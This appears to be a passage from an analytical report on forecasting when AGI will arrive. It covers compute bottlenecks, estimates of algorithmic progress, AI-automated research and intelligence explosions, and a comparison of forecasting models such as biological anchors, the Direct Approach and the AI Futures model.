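The second row uses the ideas equation with λ equal to 1, but lets progress in methods slow gradually to its new steady state, because research inputs are still growing, only more slowly. Half the adjustment takes about seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave this lag out because they expect it to be short, but including it shortens the delay by about half a year in an example that lasts only a few years.

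Under the same equation, a one-off jump in compute is worth more. A 5-fold jump brings AGI forward by eight months if it only makes training runs larger. If experiment compute also jumps 5-fold, and progress in methods depends only on experiment compute, AGI arrives about 1.1 years sooner.

### Whether chips or researchers are the bottleneck

People who think compute is the bottleneck argue that a thousand more researchers without more chips would mostly wait to test their ideas. Their opponents argue that better researchers choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early, so they can learn more from the same chips.

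Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can keep compensating for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute eventually caps the rate of progress, however many researchers there are. If it is zero, researchers and compute can be combined only in fixed proportions.

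Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If firms respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58.

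They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The second estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the version, the same 27 data points therefore imply either that researchers can easily replace compute or that they can't replace it at all.

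The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always spent a third as much on it as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. A wrong ratio would do little harm if it was constant, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of large experiments stayed the same.

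In other industries σ is usually below 1. One study put it at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what such figures would mean for AI. If labour and compute have equal weight, and research labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the pace of progress can rise at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times:

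| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum speed of progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 times is implausible, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and look for approaches that need little compute. He also points out that an AI laboratory, unlike a factory, can make its experiments need less compute by inventing better algorithms. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The manufacturing studies measured the effect of having more workers, while AI systems could also become smarter and faster. He concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

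Davidson's replies are good reasons not to apply a figure from manufacturing directly to AI, but they don't provide a measured alternative. His view of the maximum speed comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. The calculation also assumes equal weights. If compute had a weight of one third, the maximum at a σ of 0.71 would be about 16 times instead of 6. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year despite compute bottlenecks.

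### How fast methods are improving

Forecasters need to know how fast methods improve today before they can estimate the effect of a slowdown. They usually start with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used data on more than 200 language models. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, close to the 3-fold in the worked example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two other estimates, including one of about 4-fold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

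Other estimates range much more widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the gains from experiments on individual methods and got 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6-fold when data and model size stayed fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16-fold to 60-fold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold.

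| Source | Yearly improvement | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Training with data and model size fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Selected methods, 2012–2023, at the compute scale of each period |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 37) | Improvements that lengthen the time horizon |
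| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | All training, including later stages |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | The least compute any model needed to match a given capability, 2023–2025 |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Estimates for pre-training leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason, where recent gains have been large. MIRI's figure is for catching up to an existing level of capability, which can be much easier than reaching a new one. For instance, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation needs an existing model to copy, so a rate that includes it probably overstates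 how fast better methods are bringing the first AGI closer.

The estimates are also sensitive to statistical assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the analysis could confuse the effects of the two. Epoch AI reports one argument that correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers also now filter their training text heavily and write much of it with AI, and the resulting improvement in data shows up as better methods even if the algorithms haven't changed.

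In the worked example, the wait would be 3.3 years if methods improved 2-fold a year and 1.3 years if they improved 50-fold. The wait therefore varies by about two years across Epoch AI's range, which is nearly as long as the delay from halving the growth of both compute and methods.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find where the efficiency gains had come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and removed one modern component at a time to see how much compute each had saved. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the gain from moving to the transformer (the design behind today's language models). Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold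 gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

They then compared models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was only about 20-fold.

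If this is right, much of the progress that forecasters credit to better methods comes from more compute. Measured progress would then slow as soon as training runs stopped growing so fast, without the lag in the second row of the slowdown table. One of Davidson's arguments would also be weaker. He notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments at close to full size, yet progress in methods hasn't slowed. But measured progress could have kept up because existing ideas worked better in larger training runs.

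The experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate the LSTM results across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. The study left out data selection and reasoning training. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

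Researchers might also adapt if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, and it would make past progress under rapid compute growth a poor guide to how fast methods would improve without it.

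### AI systems as research labour

So far, people have done most research, and the number of skilled people grows slowly. AI systems change this because better methods let the same chips run more copies of a system or a more capable system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects because extra copies increase the amount of AI work, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks only humans can do.

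Suppose AI systems could do all the work of human researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, research labour would then grow in proportion to A. If labour is the only input that matters, putting A in place of E in the ideas equation gives

g_A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, each percentage gain from better methods comes faster than the last, even without new chips. People in the field call this a software intelligence explosion. If λ/β is below 1, progress jumps when the AI researchers arrive but then slows. If labour has two thirds of the weight and experiment compute has the rest, λ/β has to exceed 1.5 for progress to keep accelerating without new chips.

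*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use 0.95 for OpenAI. These values fall on both sides of 1 and of 1.5, so they don't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the ratio is probably above 1 because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. But they measure that effort by the number of human researchers. If growth in experiment compute caused much of the improvement, their method overstates the returns to labour. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that such an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of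 fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems, which don't yet do all the research work, already help enough for progress to speed up without growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that methods and research effort have both tripled each year, so λ/β is 1. They also assume that a 1 per cent improvement in methods raises the exponential of the index by 6.5 per cent. Under these assumptions, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

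Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, their productivity rose by 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

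The threshold depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. If they improve 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still grows 3-fold, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

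Other evidence from 2026 shows AI taking on more of the research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. According to Anthropic's September index of research automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for that index, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

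Epoch AI's *AI software progress* offers some evidence from outside the companies' own surveys. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. This suggests they are programming faster, but they may still have to wait for chips to test their code.

The best evidence against self-sustaining acceleration comes from a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for public speed contests. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. If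 agents only find the easy improvements sooner, running more of them will speed up progress only briefly.

A burst could also end because AI improves only part of the process. If two steps each use half the compute and AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing, total efficiency can only double until somebody improves the other. Large numbers of AI researchers would also have to divide their work and combine the results, which Epoch AI argues could limit progress even after full automation.

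Acceleration might also be limited to tasks where success is quick and easy to test, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than faster progress across all abilities. AGI requires the broader progress, because a system that quickly improves training code may still lack the judgement needed for other professional work.

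## How forecasting models turn compute and investment into an AGI date

The worked example showed how long effective compute would take to grow to a single invented requirement, 1,000 times today's level. Models of AGI's arrival make the same kind of calculation with ranges instead of single numbers. Researchers published six influential models between 2020 and 2025, and over that period the central dates moved from about 2050 to the early 2030s. The dates moved mainly because modellers raised their estimates of how fast effective compute grows and began to count the help that AI gives to AI research, not because anyone discovered how much compute AGI needs.

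### The common recipe

The modeller begins by estimating R, the compute that developers would need to train AGI with the methods of some fixed year, often 2020. Three further estimates describe what developers will have in each later year: the money they spend on their largest training run (I), the computing that a dollar buys (F, in FLOP per dollar) and the improvement in methods since the fixed year (A). Money times FLOP per dollar gives training compute, and multiplying by A turns this into effective compute. AGI becomes affordable in the first year in which

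A × I × F > R

All four numbers are uncertain, so the modeller gives each a range and has a computer draw values from the ranges many times. The probability of AGI by 2035 is the share of draws in which effective compute passes the requirement by then. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year and requirements of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times today's level are equally likely. The probability of AGI is then 25 per cent after 1.9 years, 50 per cent after 2.8 years, 75 per cent after 3.7 years and 100 per cent after 5.6 years.

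In the simplest models, investment matters only because it buys larger training runs. In more elaborate models, it also funds research, which raises A and F.

### Biological anchors

For decades, forecasters have estimated when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) recall in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s.

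In 2020, Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison into a probability model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates, called anchors, of how much computing it took to "train" the human brain. The table gives each anchor's median and weight, taken from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

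| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above for a brain-sized network, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
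| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the "horizon", which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Writing a sentence gives feedback almost at once, while running a company may not give any for years, and nobody knew which kind of task AGI would need to train on.

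Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. She capped it at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy, citing past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She assumed the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and methods would become twice as efficient every two to three years. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. The model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

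Growth has been much faster than this. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, with compute contributing 3.6-fold and methods 3-fold. It finds that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but expected methods to improve by only about 30 per cent a year. Improving 3-fold a year makes methods 243 times as efficient after five years, compared with less than 4 times at 30 per cent a year.

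Cotra based her figure on a study of image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she expected researchers to improve general abilities more slowly than scores on one narrow test. Hadshar, who compared Cotra's forecasts with other people's, notes that Cotra reported spending less time on this input than on any other. The 3-fold rate is also disputed.

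Cotra's spending forecast may also become less accurate from now on. She expected spending to double every two years after 2025, but OpenAI plans to triple its compute budget in 2026 alone. That budget covers much more than one training run, so the comparison is loose.

At the newer growth rates, training runs would reach most of her anchors within a decade of one another. If methods had improved 3-fold a year since 2020, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is already above the lifetime anchor. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training run would pass the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium one in 2030, the long one in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037. Chip output and power supply probably can't support the growth that the later dates require. Sarma and colleagues report that,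 with newer data, the central estimates of compute-based models are around 2030.

### Research effort as a series of trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability a person should give to AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He did not estimate how much compute AGI would require. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

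Davidson started with a rule that Laplace devised for events about which we know almost nothing. After n failed attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. AI research had 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20 per cent. But the rule would also have given AI researchers a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and chose 1/300 as a central estimate for the first year. The chance after n failures is then 1/(300 + n), and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 4 per cent.

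If each calendar year counts as one attempt to build AGI, spending has no effect on the forecast. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions. According to Epoch AI, one counted an attempt for each 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far, and the other for each 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system.

| What counts as an attempt | AGI by 2036, central case | AGI by 2036, high case |
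|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 9% |
| 1 per cent more researcher-years | 8% | 15% |
| 1 per cent more compute | 15% | 22% |

The faster compute grows, the more attempts each year contains. A 4-fold increase equals about 139 successive increases of 1 per cent, while a 2-fold increase equals about 70, so the chance of AGI in a year of 2-fold growth is roughly half as large. This is close to Todd's argument that AGI is most likely to arrive while inputs are growing fastest.

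Davidson combined the three versions, assigning an initial probability of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible, and got an 8 per cent probability of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1 to 18 per cent. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, so it was not meant as a complete forecast. Five years of evidence about capabilities now matters much more than the prior.

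### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI released a model called the Direct Approach, which replaces the brain with a test of writing. If an AI model can write a whole scientific paper that an expert judge can't tell from a human expert's work, it can probably automate a good deal of science. Epoch AI estimated the compute this would take from a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs:

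L = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, and a, b, α and β are constants. As N and D grow, L falls towards E, and a judge needs a longer sample of the model's text to tell that a machine wrote it. The compute requirement is the amount of compute at which the judge needs a sample about as long as a scientific paper.

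Epoch AI had to guess how long the sample needs to be, and its range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (fragments of words). It also assumed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, which lowers the compute requirement. It took that number from an internal poll and considers it perhaps the most subjective in the model. Because there may be ways to automate science with less compute, Epoch AI treated the result as a rough upper limit and scaled it down, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30.

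On the supply side, the model starts from a training run that costs $61 million in 2023. Spending then grows at a chosen rate until it approaches a ceiling of between about 0.01 and 1.5 per cent of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. In the first version, spending rose by 34 to 91 per cent a year. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised this to 146 to 246 per cent and assumed somewhat faster progress in methods. With these and other revisions, the model now gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its researchers' overall view.

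### The same model with other people's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, had collected alternative estimates of these inputs in 2022. Its tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, and 89 experts. They debated for months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar and FRI later put these forecasts into the first version of the Direct Approach and kept its other inputs unchanged.

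| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in methods | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

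The same requirement produced dates 29 years apart. Growth in spending contributed the most to the gap, followed closely by improvement in methods. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's cover 80 per cent of its probability and the forecasters' run from their median 5th percentile to their median 95th, but this hardly matters because the spending ranges don't overlap.

Actual spending soon left the forecasters' ranges behind. Epoch AI's model assumes that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. If that improved 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $560 million in 2025. The various assumptions imply these costs for the largest run that year:

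| Assumption | Implied cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $37–39 million |
| Experts | $63–72 million |
| Epoch AI, first version | $108–220 million |
| Epoch AI, revised in October 2023 | $370–730 million |
| Rough cost of Grok 4's training run | $560 million |

The estimate for Grok 4 could easily be off by a factor of two, but it would have to be off by a factor of 14 to match the superforecasters' prediction. Even at 11 per cent growth, they would have expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $65 million, roughly what Epoch AI thinks a leading developer spent in 2023.

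Forecasters who expected spending growth to level off gave several reasons. One team noted that training costs had apparently stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, or the possibility that recent spending was just researchers showing off. Those who expected more spending cited rivalry between the United States and China, and a public project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Few of these arguments were foolish in 2022. But assuming that a young, fast-growing investment trend is about to flatten is a strong claim, and in this case it moved the forecast date by decades.

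On methods, too, most estimates for language models now fall within Epoch AI's range and above the forecasters'. Part of the reason is that the tournament question asked about efficiency in recognising images, and some teams gave low forecasts because people had stopped submitting results to the relevant leaderboard.

Cotra's model behaved similarly. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gave a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. Cotra's own figure for 2100 was 78 per cent. When Hadshar and FRI checked in 2023, some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong, even though the superforecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

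Most of the disagreement remains even when the model uses the forecasters' own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent when FRI asked them directly. With the experts' inputs, the model gave 65 per cent, while the experts gave 16 per cent. FRI's question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output rises more than 15 per cent above its previous peak, and many people doubt that even very capable AI would make the economy grow so fast. The forecasters may also have doubted that enough compute would produce such AI at all.

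### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

In the Direct Approach and biological anchors, the modeller chooses in advance how fast methods and chips improve. In Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, those rates depend on investment. The model includes spending on training runs, AI software research and chip research, and uses a version of the ideas equation to convert the research spending into better software and hardware. As AI systems become able to do more tasks, they add to the research workforce and to economic output, which both speed up the growth of effective compute.

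Davidson defined AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and his median estimate was that it would require 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. He focused mainly on takeoff speed, the time between AI that can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. He guessed that automating all of them would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 per cent.

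In a simple calculation that assumes no help from AI, effective compute grows about 5-fold a year at first. Growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used for their biggest training run. Crossing the whole gap takes 8 years. Modeling the bottlenecks in human investment more fully raises this to 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy cuts it to 5. When Davidson varied all the inputs at random, the median was about 3 years, partly because the gap has to be small whenever AGI is easy to develop.

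Davidson's model put the median arrival of AGI at 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors with the same compute requirement. The ten-year difference therefore comes entirely from how the two models treat investment and research. Davidson allowed a higher maximum spend on a training run, included the feedback from automation, and accounted for the possibility that developers might use enormous amounts of compute to run less capable systems. Like Cotra, he greatly underestimated how fast methods would improve. According to Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, updating the model with newer data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

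Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines the same kind of compute requirement and research automation with a model of the whole economy, so investment in AI depends on its returns instead of following an assumed trend. GATE's median inputs give an AGI date of 2034.

None of these models includes training data as a separate input, and Davidson's also leaves out most delays between developing a system and using it. If an AI system could do much of the chip research but new factories still took four or five years to build, the feedback through hardware would be slower than his results suggest.

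### The AI Futures model

The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 still calculates effective compute, but it estimates how much is needed by extrapolating the time horizons that METR measures on coding tasks. The modellers guess how long a task AI would have to complete to replace a project's entire coding staff, then calculate when the trend will reach that length.

The model extends the trend in time horizons, but slows it when growth in compute or research staff slows, and speeds it up as AI helps with research. It also allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, on the reasoning that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

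Once coding is automated, progress depends mostly on what the modellers call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Help with coding matters less and less because experiments still need chips. The next milestone is an AI researcher as good as the best human one, which makes human researchers unnecessary. A software intelligence explosion then begins if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the project gets more chips.

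Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, got a median date of late 2030 for automated coding using his preferred inputs. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He gave automated coding a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. He also gave a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. AGI would arrive between automated coding and superintelligence.

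The group's previous model, from April 2025, put a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028. The new model puts it three to five years later, mainly because the modellers became less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Changes to the model affected their views more than new evidence did. Data since then suggest an earlier date. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months, well below the average since 2019.

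| Model | Target | Central forecast when published | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 (Cotra, 2022) |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | AGI | 8% by 2036 | – |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Transformative AI | 2036 | 2029 |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | AGI | 2043 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE (2025) | AGI | 2034 | – |
| AI Futures (December 2025) | Automation of coding | About 2032 | – |

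The models' agreement on dates around 2030 is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share data on compute and methods, and several estimate the requirement in the same way. An error in any of these shared inputs would probably affect most of the models, so averaging their medians would not make the result much more reliable.

### The compute requirement is a guess

R is often where critics of these models start. Sarma and colleagues point out that Cotra assumed the link between the brain's computing and AGI without demonstrating it, and that estimates of the brain's computing vary by orders of magnitude. They add that modest changes in these estimates can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model. The Direct Approach also assumes a link that hasn't been demonstrated, because no experiment shows that a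 model whose papers look like an expert's can do the expert's research.

Cotra spread her probability across requirements from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP and beyond. This uncertainty matters less when growth is faster. Every extra factor of ten in the requirement delays AGI by about 2.6 years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth she expected, but by only about one year at the recent pace of 10.7-fold. An error of a factor of 1,000 would therefore shift the forecast by nearly eight years at Cotra's pace and about three at the recent one. If growth slows around 2030, the guess about R will matter more again for any requirement that developers haven't reached by then.

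This reply works only if some amount of compute would be enough to train AGI. Davidson explicitly assumes that experts in 2020 could have done so with enough compute and a few years to experiment with it. On this assumption, better methods only reduce the amount of compute needed.

### Compute may not be enough

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects this assumption. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his view, language models that predict the next token can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer. Other sceptics accept deep learning as a foundation but expect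 that brittleness, a shortage of data or poor causal reasoning will require large departures from current methods. Some of them put AGI in the 2050s or later.

People who expect scaling to suffice reply that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that new ideas depend on compute. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many successful deep learning methods decades before computers were fast enough for them to work well. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures modellers, thinks AI progress over the past decade has mostly meant overcoming one supposed limitation after another. But he takes two possible limitations seriously, which are learning continuously on the job and learning from little data. He doesn't know how close AI is to human level on either.

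Recent evidence is compatible with both positions. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six leading models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The models therefore still lack something that benchmarks measure poorly, though larger training runs may supply it.

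If AGI needs a new idea, it arrives once both the idea and enough compute exist. Forecasters can account for this without building a new model. Someone who accepts the Direct Approach's 57 per cent probability of AGI by 2030, but sees only a 50 per cent chance that compute alone is enough, would cut the figure to about 29 per cent, then add something for the chance that researchers find the missing idea in time. If an idea is missing, extra training compute matters less, but extra researchers and experiments still help because they make the discovery more likely.

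### Extrapolating benchmarks instead

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues argue that forecasters no longer need the brain as a reference point, because they can watch AI systems improve on tests. They consider METR's time horizons the best available measure of this improvement. A trend in capabilities also has the advantage of reflecting everything that makes AI better, including sources of progress that nobody has thought to include in a compute model.

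They also give some weight to a cruder trend, the growth in the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. They admit that every fast-growing technology sector before AI eventually levelled off and that no particular level of revenue marks the arrival of AGI.

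Benchmarks have a problem similar to the one with R, because somebody still has to decide what score or time horizon amounts to AGI. A model's score on a coding test may also be a poor guide to how well it can do the work of a lawyer or a manager. Developers can train models for closely watched tests, and test questions can leak into the training data. Models are also nearing the limit of what existing tests can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

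Extrapolating capabilities is probably the better forecasting method if investment continues as before, because it relies on measured performance. But extrapolation alone can't show how a change in investment would affect the forecast. A trend line fitted to time horizons by calendar date gives the same value for 2030 whether compute grows 4-fold a year or stops growing. To estimate the effect of halving that growth, a forecaster has to specify how the trend depends on compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and the AI Futures modellers do, and this requires the assumptions of the older models.

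### What expert panels expected in 2026

Most of the models now give much earlier dates than people do in surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Panellists estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

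Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by around 2057. These figures are rough because they mix medians from two questions, but the Direct Approach passes 50 per cent much earlier, by 2030.

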